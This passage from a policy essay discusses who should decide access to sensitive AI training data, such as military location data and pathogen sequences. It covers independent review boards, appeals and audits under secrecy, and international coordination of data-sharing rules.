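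*Corporate data enablers* proposes another check, examining data when a state reviews a new weapon. It also proposes that states make special agreements with the technology companies that supply the data. A review could catch a poor dataset before an army relied on it, but the state developing the weapon would be reviewing its own weapon.

The answers differ most for location data, where the people at risk are neither the applicant nor the owner. An independent decision is therefore most valuable there, although the most developed proposals for independent bodies concern biology. Dividing the decision among the candidates would work better than giving it all to one. The ministry could identify military secrets, owners could enforce the promises they made, the agency could handle routine requests, and a board could settle disputes and decide on military uses of civilian personal data.

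### Audit and appeal when the data is secret

To appeal a decision, a person has to know that it was made and why. The drone company would at least know that it had been refused, although the only reason given might be "national security". The bus passengers would probably never learn of the targeting programme's request, so they could not object to its approval. The board could appoint a lawyer with a security clearance to argue the passengers' side in private. The lawyer could see the evidence but could not ask the passengers about it, so this would only partly replace a public hearing.

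The United States already lets people authorised to hold classified information challenge its status, under a 2009 executive order. Appeals go to a panel of officials from bodies including the Defense, State and Justice departments and the National Archives. The panel's work shows that officials can review secrets without publishing them. But the panel decides whether information should be classified, not who may train a model on it, and its members work for the government whose decisions they review.

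Auditors usually need clearances from the government they are auditing, and a ministry could delay an audit by withholding records. The law that creates the board should therefore give it direct access to the logs, and someone other than the requesting agency should store them.

If the board published the numbers of requests, refusals, missed deadlines and successful appeals, outsiders could see some of what it does. But small counts can reveal secrets. If the figures show one military request for pathogen data in a year, a foreign intelligence service may guess which laboratory made it. The board could combine several years of figures for rare categories and still publish annual totals for the whole pool.

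### Shared rules across borders

Strict controls on a data pool in one country achieve little if a laboratory elsewhere publishes the same data. Bloomfield and colleagues accept that their framework will work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. They are hopeful because no country benefits from the spread of dangerous abilities and governments have cooperated on large projects such as the Human Genome Project.

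The genome project is an encouraging but imperfect comparison. Its members agreed to publish data, and each contribution was useful even if another country did nothing. An agreement to restrict data is more fragile, because one member can undo everyone else's restrictions on a dataset by publishing it.

Countries also disagree about who owns biological data. Strobeyko (2026), in *When science meets sovereignty*, reports that there are no agreed international rules for pathogen sequence data, and that more states are asserting control over it through national laws. Those laws cover who can access the data and how benefits, such as vaccines developed from it, are shared. A country that feels it received few vaccines in return for its virus samples may not accept a foreign board's decision about who can use its sequences.

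Military allies have a stronger common interest, but their systems often don't work together. In 2024, NATO started a pilot to connect members' data while leaving it in separate systems. According to Kot and colleagues, it was still unclear whether the alliance would use the pilot to develop AI. The trade-offs also differ between allies, since a country at war may accept privacy risks that a country at peace would not.

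Countries could start by adopting common rules while each keeps its own data and makes its own final decisions. They could agree on how to describe a dataset, what each risk tier means, how to check a user's identity and how quickly to warn one another about a leak. A Canadian laboratory could then apply to a British pool in terms that British reviewers understood, and Britain could still refuse. This would work best for pathogen data, where most governments fear the same outcome. It would be much harder for targeting data, because a person whom one country considers a legitimate target may be a citizen of another.
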